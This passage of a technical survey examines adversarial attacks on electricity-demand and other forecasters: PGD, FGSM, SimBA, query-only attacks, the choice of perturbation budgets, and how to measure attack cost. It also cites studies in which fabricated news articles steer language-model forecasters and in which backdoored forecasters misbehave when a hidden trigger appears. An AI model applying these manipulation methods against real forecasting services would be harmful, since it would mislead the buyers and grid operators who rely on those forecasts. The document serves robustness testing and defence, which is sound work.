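Kortmann and Cramer showed how far forecast error and cost can diverge. They simulated a factory that stores its product and so can shift production to the hours when electricity should be cheapest. The factory relied on a neural network's forecasts of German day-ahead prices, and they attacked these forecasts in two ways. One attack pushed the forecast as far as possible from the clean one. The other pushed it towards a mirror image, in which expensive hours looked cheap and vice versa.

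The first attack moved the forecasts two to three times as far as the mirror attack, by either absolute or squared differences, but the mirror attack cost the factory more. The first attack tended to raise or lower all the day's forecast prices together, which barely affected the hours the factory chose because it had to make the same amount each day. The test covered only November 2024, but the reasoning applies to any buyer that chooses between hours by price.

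The usual way to measure such costs is decision regret, which *DFF* (2025) defines as

$$\mathrm{regret}=C(\text{decision based on the forecast})-C(\text{best possible decision}),$$

where $C$ is the cost once the outcome is known. The cost of an attack is the regret with it minus the regret without it. The best possible decision cancels out, so the tester only has to work out what the buyer would have paid with each forecast.

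Subtracting the clean regret matters because ordinary forecasts also lead to imperfect decisions. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied forecasters trained to misbehave when a hidden pattern appears in their input. In one task, keeping voltages safe on a local grid, the operating cost under attack was 87 per cent above the best possible level, but it was already 11 per cent above that level with an untampered forecaster. They also counted how often voltages went outside the permitted range, since some failures are hard to price. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) similarly examines whether altered demand forecasts would cause a plan for restoring power to fail.

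For the electricity retailer, a decision measure could include both the share of hours in which the attack changes how much power the retailer buys and the extra cost. Suppose the retailer rounds each forecast to the nearest MWh and buys that amount. At the earlier prices, each missing MWh costs it an extra €120. If it can sell a surplus MWh for only €40, half of what it paid, it loses €40 on each surplus MWh.

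| Hour | Used (MWh) | Clean forecast | Attacked forecast | Bought, clean | Bought, attacked | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 p.m. | 48 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 48 | 48 | €0 |
| 6–7 p.m. | 50 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 50 | 48 | €240 |
| 7–8 p.m. | 47 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 49 | 48 | −€40 |
| 8–9 p.m. | 46 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 46 | 45 | €120 |

The attack changes the purchase in three of the four hours and costs the retailer €320. The MAE rises only from 0.7 to 0.9 MWh, a low RED of about 0.3. Between seven and eight, the attack saves the retailer money because the clean forecast was too high. The tester should report the hours separately, since the attacker in the threat model cares only about the hour from six to seven.

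The result depends on how the retailer buys energy. A retailer that bought up to the 90 per cent quantile would need the same calculation for that quantile, and one that bought in blocks of 5 MWh might not notice the attack.

### Noise, repeat runs and placebos

Some of what looks like the effect of an attack would have happened anyway. A test needs controls to show how much.

One control is random noise of the same size as the attack and under the same constraints. The cold-storage company can only lower its readings, so comparing its attack with noise that also raises them would overstate how much computing the attack adds. A fairer control hides the same share of consumption in 24 randomly chosen hours. If that lowers the forecast by 0.9 MWh and the computed attack lowers it by 1 MWh, the company hardly needs to compute anything, and the retailer should worry about crude fraud.

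Language-model forecasters also give different answers when run twice on the same question, and these differences are the noise floor. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, two runs of one forecaster with no attack differed by 0.06 on average, and 12 per cent of the forecasts crossed 0.5. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, 17 per cent of the stock forecasts that opposed the attacker reversed in a second run with no attack. Noise especially affects the reversal rate, which counts only forecasts that initially opposed the attacker, so random movement can only add to the attacker's score. Numeric forecasters that draw random samples also need repeat runs, but one that always returns the same forecast for the same input has a noise floor of zero.

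A placebo is a harmless change of the same kind as the attack. *The Corroboration Illusion* added five balanced articles on the topic of each question, which moved 30 per cent of the eligible forecasts from "no" to "yes". Five fabricated articles moved 74 per cent, so the false content accounted for about 44 percentage points. *One Fabrication Is Enough* replaced the fabricated article with a genuine one, which changed 22 per cent of stock decisions, compared with 64 per cent for the fabrication. For the retailer, a placebo could be a routine correction, such as late readings from meters that had lost their connection.

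Results also need confidence intervals, which can be too narrow if forecasts that share inputs are treated as independent. *One Fabrication Is Enough* based its reversal rate of 82 per cent for stocks on 1,440 forecasts, but these came from only 163 questions, and forecasts for the same question share the same news and the same fabricated article. The researchers therefore used a bootstrap that resampled questions. They repeatedly drew a new set of questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate each time to see how much it varied. The 95 per cent interval ran from 78 to 86 per cent. Treating all 1,440 forecasts as independent would have given roughly 80 to 84, half the width. Numeric tests can have the same problem because the input windows for two successive hours share 335 of their 336 readings, so resampling whole weeks is safer than resampling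 hours.

### When an attack leaves accuracy unchanged

A provider that monitors its model's accuracy can still miss attacks, because an attacker who chooses which way to push a forecast without knowing the outcome will sometimes push it toward the correct answer.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, the forecasters got the direction of stock returns right 48 per cent of the time without the attack and 52 per cent with it, a difference within the margin of error. But accuracy fell from 50 to 15 per cent when the fabricated article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46 to 86 per cent when it pointed the right way. The two groups of questions were about the same size, so the changes cancelled out. Someone using such a forecaster would be making the bets the attacker wanted without seeing any decline in its overall accuracy.

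An attack can improve a forecaster's score. One forecaster in *The Corroboration Illusion* gave events an average probability of 0.49, but only 15 per cent of them happened. Fabricated articles arguing for "no" improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217 because they pushed down forecasts that were mostly too high. An attack that lowers forecasts could also improve the retailer's score if its service usually forecasts too much demand.

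A robustness test should measure how far an attack moves the forecast towards the attacker's goal, compared with the forecast from unaltered inputs. It should also report accuracy separately for cases where the attacker's direction turned out right and cases where it turned out wrong, because gains in the first group can hide losses in the second. A provider can do this in a test, where it knows the attacker's direction, but not in normal operation, so steady accuracy in normal operation is poor evidence that nobody is tampering.

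### Choosing a perturbation budget

All of these measures depend on how much the attacker may change the input. Researchers often set this limit at a few round numbers, which is reasonable for comparing models but of little use to a buyer.

Zhang and colleagues limit both the share of values the attacker may alter and the size of each change. The smallest share they test is a quarter of the window, but the cold-storage company can alter only 24 of 336 readings, or 7 per cent. They scale the size limit by the variance of the series. If the retailer's hourly totals have a standard deviation of 8 MWh, the variance is 64, and their smallest setting of 0.25 allows changes of 16 MWh. The company can manage changes of only about 1 MWh. Because variance is in squared units, the formula as printed would allow changes a thousand times larger if the retailer sent the same data in kilowatt-hours. Using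 the standard deviation would avoid this, but the limit would still be 2 MWh, twice what the company can do.

A budget in physical units is easier to judge. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) let the attacker change temperature forecasts by up to 4°F. A grid engineer can say whether an error of that size would look suspicious, but would struggle to judge a budget of "0.25". Changes within the 4°F limit were enough to lower demand forecasts by more than 1,000 MW, and in some simulated cases the operator scheduled too few power stations to meet demand.

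Sensor error sets a natural lower limit on the size of changes worth testing. If the cold-storage company's meters are accurate to within 1 per cent, changes of that size would be almost impossible to prove, but they would alter a total of 50 MWh by only 0.02 MWh. The retailer can ignore them unless many customers act together.

A perturbation budget based on plausible fraud would be larger. Under the threat model, the company could hide half its consumption for 24 hours before somebody noticed the effect on its bill. *Guarding the Grid* (2023), a study of households that report false demand to an automated pricing scheme, cites earlier work in which cheating cut an attacker's costs by up to half. It also considers attackers who spread the false demand across several consumers. A retailer with three similar cold-storage customers might therefore test a combined budget for all three.

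The third source is what the input checks let through. If the service rejects any total that differs by more than 10 per cent from the same hour a week earlier, a tester can send data with increasingly large changes to see which ones it accepts. Kortmann and Cramer checked plots of the altered inputs by eye. They judged that changes above about a tenth of a standard deviation would stand out, and they removed impossible values such as solar power at night. Within that limit, the factory kept about 90 per cent of its savings from shifting production. This result is reassuring only if somebody looks at the data, and many forecasting services receive their data automatically.

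A limit on each value can also misrepresent how noticeable a change is. If a meter's clock is an hour slow, many of its readings will be far off even though the curve looks normal. *TSFool* (2022), a study of attacks on time-series classifiers, reports this kind of objection to per-value limits and uses DTW instead to measure the size of a change.

For a language-model forecaster, the attacker's budget usually limits how many articles the attacker can publish and what the articles may contain. *The Corroboration Illusion* varied the number from one to ten per question and barred the articles from mentioning the forecasting question. A tester could also set the budget in money, based on the cost of placing an article on sites the forecaster searches.

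## Altering the numbers in a query

The cold-storage company can choose 24 of the retailer's hourly totals and lower each by about two per cent. The harm depends on which hours it picks. Finding the most damaging change within a perturbation budget is a search problem, and it has an exact solution for the simplest kind of forecaster.

### The linear case

Take again the forecaster that predicts a weighted sum of the $n$ values in its window, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. The attacker's advantage over noise is the worst possible shift divided by the typical random one:

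$$\frac{\sum_i|w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\le\sqrt{n}.$$

The ratio of an attack's effect to that of noise reaches $\sqrt n$ when all the weights are the same size, or roughly 10 for a window of 96 values. If the forecaster just repeats the last value, only one weight matters and the ratio is 1, so a clever attacker does no better than noise.

An adversarial change can shift a forecast much more than random noise does and still shift it only slightly. When the weights are all positive and add up to 1, the forecast is a weighted average of past values, so it can't move by more than the largest change to any one of them. If the retailer's service averaged 336 hourly values with equal weights, and the company subtracted 1 MWh from 24 of them, the forecast would fall by only 0.07 MWh.

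A forecaster that extends trends is easier to manipulate. The simplest one assumes that the next change will equal the last one, so $f(x)=x_n+(x_n-x_{n-1})=2x_n-x_{n-1}$. If the company lowers only the latest hourly total, by 1 MWh, the forecast falls by 2 MWh, twice the threshold in the retailer's threat model.

A neural network responds to small changes in a particular window approximately as a linear model would. The weights of that linear model make up the gradient, which most attacks try to estimate.

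### The search problem

Zhang and colleagues, who attacked six time-series foundation models, write the general problem as

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \sigma\,\mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big),\qquad \mathcal S=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_0\le rn,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\mathcal L$ is a distance such as the mean squared error, and $y$ is a reference forecast. The set $\mathcal S$ is the perturbation budget, which lets the attacker change at most a share $r$ of the $n$ values, each by at most $\varepsilon$. In an untargeted attack, $\sigma$ is $+1$ and $y$ is the clean forecast, since the true outcome is not yet known. The search then moves the model's forecast as far from $y$ as it can. In a targeted attack, $\sigma$ is $-1$, $y$ is the forecast the attacker wants, and the search tries to bring the model's forecast close to $y$.

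Zhang and colleagues build their targets by transforming the clean forecast $\hat y_\tau$ for each step $\tau$ into $a\,\hat y_\tau+c(\tau)$. Setting $a=2$ doubles the forecast, and $c(\tau)=b\tau$ adds a drift that grows with every step. If $c$ is nonzero only in certain hours, it shifts only those hours. Setting $a=-1$ flips the forecast around zero, which would give the retailer negative demand, so a tester would flip a demand forecast around its own average instead. With $a=-1$ and $c=100$, a forecast of 40, 50 and 60 MWh becomes 60, 50 and 40.

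An attacker who only cares about the trend needn't spell out a whole target. *Targeted Manipulation* puts the slope of the forecast directly into the quantity to be minimised,

$$\text{loss}=c\,e^{-t\,d\,m},$$

where $m$ is the slope between the first and last predicted values, $t$ is $+1$ for a rise and $-1$ for a fall, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. The loss shrinks as the slope moves the way the attacker wants. A second version takes $m$ from the line of best fit, because moving the endpoints can leave the overall trend as it was. The model under attack predicted 20 days of share prices from the previous 100, after training on 360 stocks from the S&P 500, and the attacks doubled the slope of its forecasts.

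The forecaster in the same study takes the price as input, along with moving averages and other figures calculated from it. The attack alters only the price and recalculates the other figures at every step. Testers should do the same, because altering the moving averages separately could produce inputs that no price history could generate, and a weakness found that way might not exist in practice.

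Choosing which values to change is harder than choosing how much to change them. There are about $3\times10^{36}$ ways to pick 24 hours out of 336, too many to try. Zhang and colleagues change the most recent values, which they found to be the most sensitive. *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* instead uses optimisation to search for the small set of time steps that harms the forecast most.

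An attacker who has to leave most values alone may still do nearly as much damage. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's TimesFM on hourly electricity demand from northern Illinois. TimesFM's mean absolute error on rescaled data was 0.257 without an attack, 0.425 when the attack changed every value and 0.403 when it changed 40 per cent of them. The 40 per cent attack made fewer but larger changes.

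### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, which takes little more computation than a forecast. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient once and moves every input value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. This is the best possible attack on a single output of a linear forecaster.

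In a neural network the gradient changes as the input changes, so it pays to take small steps and recalculate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the update

$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,g(\delta^{k})\Big),$$

where $g$ is the objective from the search problem, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ is the projection, which brings the perturbation back within the budget after each step. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 rounds. To simulate the cold-storage company, the projection would cancel any change that raises a reading, cap each reduction at half the company's consumption and keep only 24 of the reductions.

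The number of steps in an attack affects how much error it causes. Against TimesFM on the Illinois data, Ma and colleagues raised the error from 0.257 to 0.534 with single-step FGSM and to 0.665 with multi-step PGD, under the same budget. A tester who used only FGSM would have missed about a third of the increase in error that PGD caused.

The Carlini and Wagner attack, a standard method from image recognition, minimises the sum of the loss and the size of the perturbation, using the gradient itself rather than only its signs. *Fre-CW* adds a term that compares how strongly different frequencies, such as daily or weekly cycles, appear in the forecast and in the target. It tested these methods on PatchTST, a transformer, and DLinear, a linear forecaster. The figures below are mean absolute distances between the forecast and the target on an electricity dataset, so lower figures mean a more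 successful attack.

| Attack | DLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.255 | 0.247 |
| FGSM | 0.204 | 0.187 |
| PGD | 0.175 | 0.185 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.159 | 0.164 |
| Fre-CW | 0.151 | 0.154 |

On this dataset, the linear model was about as easy to steer as the transformer. FGSM is no longer the best attack on the linear model, because the target is 96 numbers and one full-sized step overshoots some of them.

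These results show how well an attacker can control a forecast more than how much harm an attack does. Without an attack, the distances between the forecasts and the targets are about as large as the ordinary errors of such models, so the researchers must have built the targets by adding 10 per cent to the true outcomes, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Many of the attacked forecasts were probably more accurate than the clean ones.

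#### Forecasts made of random samples

Gradient attacks on forecasters date back to at least 2020, when Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues published *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*. They attacked models of the same type as DeepAR, a forecaster that Amazon had built into SageMaker. Such a model predicts a probability distribution for the next hour, draws a value from it, and feeds that value back in to predict the following hour. It repeats the whole process many times and summarises the resulting paths. No formula links the input to the average of these random paths, so an attacker cannot differentiate it directly.

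The solution was to draw the random numbers in advance. If $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation predicted for step $i$, the model's draw is $y_i=\mu_i+\eta_i s_i$, where $\eta_i$ comes from a standard normal distribution. Once $\eta_i$ is fixed, each path is an ordinary function of the input and has a gradient, and the attacker averages the gradients over many paths. An alternative that doesn't fix the draws gave much noisier gradient estimates. Dang-Nhu and colleagues used the method on stock trading and electricity consumption. It also works for summaries other than the average, so an attacker could widen the forecast range used by a retailer that buys enough stock to cover the 90 per cent quantile of demand.

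### Attacks that need only queries

An attacker can send inputs to a private model such as TimeGPT and read its forecasts, but cannot calculate a gradient. The attacker can instead estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing each value slightly in turn and measuring how the forecast changes. For a window of 96 values, one estimate takes 97 queries: one for the original window and one for each changed value.

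This is cheap for a determined attacker. Ma and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 calls to TimeGPT, or about a cent each. The retailer's 336-hour window would take 337 calls, which would cost a little over $3. Repeating the estimate for each of 300 PGD steps would cost about $1,000, but an attacker who can make only small changes may need just one estimate. The cold-storage company's greater difficulty is still that it doesn't know the other customers' readings and would have to run these calls on guessed values.

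Researchers have tried to use fewer queries. Zhang and colleagues tested a finite-difference method called ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) and found it the weakest of their attacks. Its poor result mostly reflects their limit of 500 queries on windows of 128 values. If ZOO nudges each value both up and down, estimating one gradient takes 256 queries, so it never completed two.

SimBA, short for "simple black-box attack", makes no estimate of the gradient. It works through a list of possible changes in random order:

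1. Add a small amount of the next change on the list and query the model.
2. If the forecast moves the right way, keep the change.
3. If not, try subtracting it, and keep that if it helps.
4. If neither helps, drop it and go on.

The list can consist of single readings, smooth waves across the whole window, or wavelets, which are short patterns that affect a limited stretch of time. The choice matters a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, wavelets worked best, followed by single readings and then smooth waves.

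A third approach adds random patterns to the whole window. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes this method, natural evolution strategies, as applied to images. The attacker draws $m$ random patterns $u_j$, adds a little of each to the input, and averages the patterns after weighting them by the results:

$$\nabla g(\delta)\approx\frac{1}{m\,s}\sum_{j=1}^{m}g(\delta+s\,u_j)\,u_j,$$

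where $s$ sets the size of the probes. Patterns that help count for more, so the average points roughly along the gradient. The 2018 work drew only smooth patterns, which leaves fewer directions to search.

*TSFAdv* does something similar for forecasts. It examines how sensitive forecasters are to changes in the strength and timing of each frequency, then favours those with the most effect. With 200 queries per attack on seven forecasting architectures, it reports median gains over other attacks of 38.78 per cent in dynamic time warping distance and 26.47 per cent in slope misalignment. These relative gains don't show how many megawatt-hours an attack would shift a demand forecast.

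#### Directional Gradient Approximation

The attack in most tests of TimeGPT is Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA), from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*. Its target is pure noise with the same average and spread as the input, so a successful attack makes the forecast lose its daily or weekly pattern. It adds a small random signal $\theta$ to the input, measures how the distance to the target changes, and estimates the gradient for each value as

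$$g_i=\frac{\mathcal L\big(f(x+\theta),y\big)-\mathcal L\big(f(x),y\big)}{\theta_i}.$$

It then changes every value by $\varepsilon$ according to the sign of $g_i$.

This needs only two queries, but the formula as published gives a weak attack. The numerator is the same for every $i$, so the signs of the $g_i$ either all match those of $\theta$ or are all opposite. In effect, the attacker tries one random pattern and then uses either that pattern or its negative. On a linear forecaster with 96 equal weights, this would typically achieve about a tenth of the worst possible shift. Random noise would shift the forecast about as far, but in the wrong direction half the time. Averaging over many random signals would make the attack stronger but require more queries. Damage from DGA is therefore better treated as a minimum than as the worst case.

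An attacker can also avoid sending test queries by computing the attack on a public model and hoping it also works on the private one. This suits an attacker who expects the provider to watch for suspicious accounts. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) includes such transfer attacks in its experiments.

### Six foundation models under attack

Zhang and colleagues ran PGD and SimBA against six models on eight datasets: road traffic, IT systems, electricity, transformer temperatures, sales, weather, solar power and US births. Each model took a window of 128 values as input. The table gives the Relative Error Deviation (RED), averaged over sixteen attack budgets, as a range from the least affected dataset to the most affected. A RED of 1 means the attack doubled the error.

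| Model | PGD, electricity | PGD, all datasets | SimBA, electricity | SimBA, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 14.59 to 48.79 | 1.45 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.06 to 1.46 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | – | 0.05 | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | – | 0.53 | 0.52 to 2.50 |

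TimesFM stands out, although it was among the most accurate models on clean data. Without an attack, its average error on electricity was 27 per cent of consumption. A RED of 27.25 would raise that to more than seven times consumption. If the retailer's customers use 50 MWh in an hour, the forecast would typically be wrong by about 380 MWh. No buyer would act on such a forecast, so an attacker with something to gain would aim for a much smaller error.

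The budgets explain part of this. The largest allows changes as large as the input's variance at every step, though Zhang and colleagues describe the perturbations as subtle. On data rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, that is one standard deviation, about the difference between an ordinary hour and a busy one. On the retailer's raw totals it would be 64 MWh, more than its customers use in a typical hour. The study also includes no comparison with random noise of the same size, so it can't show how much of the damage came from choosing the changes well.

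UniTS did best overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on several tasks at once, which had made other kinds of network more robust. That's plausible, but the six models differ in too many ways for the experiment to isolate the effect of multi-task training.

#### Which values matter, and how many there are

Forecasts were consistently most sensitive to changes in the values closest to the start of the forecast. For the cold-storage company, this suggests that tampering would have the most effect on values from the last day or so before the retailer's noon request. It also suggests that a service should check its most recent inputs most carefully. Moirai was also unusually sensitive to changes at certain fixed positions, possibly because of how it cuts the window into patches.

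Longer windows made clean forecasts more accurate and attacks more damaging. When an attacker could change half the values, lengthening the window from 128 values to 512 raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. The longer window also let the attacker change 256 values instead of 64, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of window length. An attacker limited to 24 hours, like the company, would not gain from a longer window in the same way.

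Larger versions of a model were generally more vulnerable to PGD, except for TimesFM, whose 500-million-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 200-million-parameter one in the table. Size made no consistent difference under SimBA.

#### Steering part of a forecast

Attacks that aimed to stretch, flip or tilt the whole forecast worked better than attacks that aimed to change one part of it. For TimesFM, PGD closed 78 to 80 per cent of the distance to a drifting target, but only 29 per cent of the distance to a target with just the last quarter of the forecast shifted. With TimeMoE and UniTS, attempts to shift one part left the forecast several times further from the target than before the attack.

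Those last results are failures of the search, since leaving the query unchanged is always within the budget and would have scored zero. They shouldn't reassure the retailer in any case, because a target of this kind requires the rest of the forecast to stay the same. The cold-storage company only wants a low forecast for six to seven in the evening and has no reason to care about the other hours.

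### When the gradient hides a weakness

Against TimeMoE, PGD did less damage than SimBA on all eight datasets, even though PGD has access to everything inside the model and SimBA tries changes in random order. On US births, RED was 0.81 for PGD and 1.60 for SimBA.

The likely cause is the model's structure. TimeMoE is a "mixture of experts", in which a gate sends each piece of the input to a few of the model's many subnetworks. A small change in the input can switch a piece from one subnetwork to another and abruptly change the output. The gradient describes only smooth changes, so it misses the switch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gate disrupts the flow of gradients. This problem is called gradient masking, where the gradient is of little use to an attacker but the model is still easy to fool by other means.

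Rounding has the same effect. If a forecaster rounds each reading to the nearest 10 MWh, changing a reading from 51 to 52 leaves the rounded value at 50, so the gradient is zero, even though changing the reading from 54 to 56 would move the rounded value from 50 to 60. The version of Chronos in the study rounds its inputs this way, and TabPFN-TS also sorts values into bins, so the table has no PGD results for either model. Their scores come only from SimBA, so they cannot be compared with the other models' PGD scores.

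A provider that tests only with PGD could mistake gradient masking for robustness. A simple check is to run a query-based attack as well. If that attack does more damage than PGD despite having less information, the PGD result overstates the model's robustness, and the tester should report the worse of the two results. If the model includes a rounding step, the tester can also replace that step with a smooth function when calculating the gradient, then try the resulting perturbation on the real model.

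### TimeGPT and language models at two per cent

Liu and colleagues used a much smaller budget than Zhang and colleagues, 2 per cent of each dataset's average value, and compared DGA with random noise of the same intensity. Each model predicted 48 values from the previous 96. The results for TimeGPT vary widely:

| Dataset | Absolute error: clean | Noise | DGA | Squared error: clean | Noise | DGA |
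|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (transformers) | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| ETTh2 (transformers) | 0.297 | 0.301 | 0.312 | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.171 |
| Istanbul traffic | 1.201 | 1.204 | 1.218 | 1.890 | 1.848 | 1.918 |
| Weather | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Exchange rates | 0.368 | 0.413 | 0.556 | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |

The attack had almost no effect on ETTh1. It more than doubled the squared error on exchange rates, although noise alone raised that error by 29 per cent.

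Two things set the exchange rates apart. TimeGPT forecast them poorly even on clean data, with a squared error of 0.256 against 0.034 to 0.151 for the seven other models. A 2 per cent change is also large for a major currency, which usually moves by less than that in a day. Hourly electricity demand can swing by tens of per cent between night and evening, so a 2 per cent change there is easy to miss. A budget set as a fixed share of the average can therefore be much more severe for some series than for others.

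Liu and colleagues also attacked LLMTime, a method that writes a series as text and has a general language model continue it. With GPT-4, the squared error on Istanbul traffic was 0.805 without an attack, 0.883 with noise and 1.417 with DGA. On ETTh1, the absolute error rose from 0.202 to 0.232. The language models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

The study's results only partly support its conclusion that forecasters based on large models are less robust than smaller ones trained on each dataset. On ETTh1 and Istanbul traffic, the attack raised TimeGPT's absolute error by a smaller percentage than that of either small model. The study also says that DGA was significantly more disruptive than noise for every model and dataset, but noise was more disruptive in 7 of the 80 published comparisons. The table gives no margins of error, so a difference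 such as 0.193 against 0.198 could be due to chance.

The results indicate that a 2 per cent change can seriously damage some of TimeGPT's forecasts, and that a chosen change usually does more harm than a random one. They don't support any general figure for how vulnerable TimeGPT is. The electricity retailer can't rely on the ETTh1 result for reassurance, although 2 per cent of its 50 MWh total is about what the cold-storage company can hide. DGA is a weak attack that changed all 96 values, whereas the company can change 24 of 336 and push in only one direction. Some of these differences would make the company's attack more harmful and others less, and only a test with the company's own budget would show the net effect.

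### Newer versions

Providers replace their models faster than researchers can attack them. The TimesFM model with the enormous scores is the first, 200-million-parameter version. Ma and colleagues tested the later TimesFM 2.0, along with an unspecified version of TimeGPT, on three energy datasets. These are the absolute errors before and after DGA:

| Dataset | TimeGPT | TimesFM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
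| ETTh2 (transformers) | 0.269 → 0.345 | 0.245 → 0.324 |
| Northern Illinois demand | 0.282 → 0.448 | 0.257 → 0.425 |
| Romanian consumption | 0.154 → 0.423 | 0.208 → 0.397 |

The effect on TimeGPT is far larger than most of the effects Liu and colleagues found, but the budgets differ. Ma and colleagues give theirs as 0.2, which on rescaled data would be a fifth of a standard deviation, or 1.6 MWh for the retailer. They also made sure the attacks succeeded before testing their defence on them, which is reasonable for testing a defence but may overstate how often such attacks work. There is again no comparison with noise.

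The strongest attack in that study, PGD on the Illinois data, gave TimesFM 2.0 a RED of only 1.6. The first version scored between 15 and 49. The difference might mean the model has improved, but the data, the budget and the attacker's target also changed.

In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) used DGA to alter the input to TimesFM 2.5. They measured changes by relative squared error, which is the squared change divided by the series' squared variation around its average. A value of 1 means the change is as large as the series' ordinary ups and downs. On demand data from several American regions, DGA changed the input by 2.42 and the forecast by 0.66. On Romanian data, the figures were 2.52 and 0.52.

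The attack altered the input more than it altered the forecast. For a series like the retailer's, with a standard deviation of 8 MWh, an input change of 2.42 would mean typical alterations of about 12 MWh an hour, a quarter of the total. Forecasts should change when the input history changes that much, so this result is little evidence of whether TimesFM 2.5 is fragile. On a third dataset, of individual electricity customers, Shi and colleagues report an input change of 519,363, probably because some customers had almost flat consumption and the calculation divided by nearly zero.

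There appear to be no published attack tests of TimeGPT-2, Chronos-2 or Moirai 2, so a provider that runs one of them has no outside results to cite. If the model's parameters are public, anyone can run PGD on it, including a customer who has a few meters and would benefit from a low forecast.

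## Tampering with live feeds, shared data and training data

A customer who writes a query can put any numbers in it, but the cold-storage company controls only a few of the meters behind the retailer's totals. It has to falsify each reading before the meter sends it, without knowing what will happen in the following hours, and it can't change the reading afterwards. Anyone who heated the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport would have faced the same constraints.

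### One reading, many queries

The retailer sends the last 336 hours of readings at noon every day, so each reading appears in fourteen queries, first among the newest values and finally among the oldest. If the meter sent a false value, that value has to stay the same in all fourteen.

A small example shows how much this limits an attacker. The forecaster extends the latest trend, $f(x)=2x_n-x_{n-1}$, and reads three-hour windows. The attacker wants low forecasts and can move each reading by up to 1 MWh in either direction. On any single window, the best attack lowers the last reading by 1 MWh and raises the one before it by 1 MWh, which lowers the forecast by 3 MWh.

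| Change to | Window 1 (hours 1–3) | Window 2 (hours 2–4) | Window 3 (hours 3–5) | One value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Hour 2 | +1 | 0 | – | +1 |
| Hour 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hour 4 | – | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Hour 5 | – | – | −1 | −1 |
| Change in forecast | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3, −1 and −1 |

An attack computed separately for each window lowers hour 3 in the first query, raises it in the second and leaves it unchanged in the third, but no meter could have sent all three values for the same hour. The last column shows the best attack that uses a single value for each hour, which lowers the three forecasts by a total of 5 MWh instead of 9.

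Many published attacks break this rule because they come from image recognition, where separate images share no values. These attacks use a separate gradient for each window, and the gradient for a given hour depends on where that hour falls in the window. This doesn't matter for an attack on a single forecast, such as the one in the retailer's threat model, but the method overstates what someone could do to a feed day after day. The rule also doesn't apply to a loan applicant who writes each query from scratch. A provider can look for this kind of tampering by checking whether successive queries from one account agree where they overlap, although late corrections to meter data will cause some false alarms.

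*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* builds the rule into the attack. For each hour, the attack adds up the gradients from every window that contains the hour and changes the reading according to the sign of the sum. It repeats this ten times, and each value can change by up to 10 per cent. The researchers attacked four forecasters that predict 96 values from the previous 96, and adapted eight earlier attacks to the rule for comparison. The table shows the average rise in squared error.

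| Dataset | Best earlier attack | New attack | New attack, computed on a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperatures | 6.4% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity | 8.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

The comparison favours the new method because the researchers adapted the earlier attacks by picking one of the conflicting values for each hour at random. The rule's effect on an existing attack is more informative. On road traffic, the single-step gradient attack FGSM raised the TimesNet forecaster's error by 86 per cent when every window could have its own false values, but by only 4 per cent when each hour could have just one. The new attack raised the error by 15 per cent under the same rule.

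Longer windows weakened these attacks, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that longer windows strengthened attacks on foundation models. One possible reason is that each false reading in a longer window has to work in more queries at once.

Even the new attack has an unrealistic advantage, because it optimizes its consistent false values in hindsight. To choose the false value for noon, for example, it uses windows ending as much as four days later, along with the true outcomes.

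### Choosing the moment

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on a small neural network that forecasts household electricity use one minute ahead. The attacker knows the model's parameters but has only a rolling buffer of recent data. It calculates a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a chosen probability, and attacks only when this interval is wider than most recent ones. This happens in fewer than 10 per cent of minutes.

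Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that this increases the error by up to 2.42 times compared with an attack that ignores the interval, counting only the attacked minutes. They treat a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it normally indicates uncertainty, so their attack picks minutes that are already hard to forecast.

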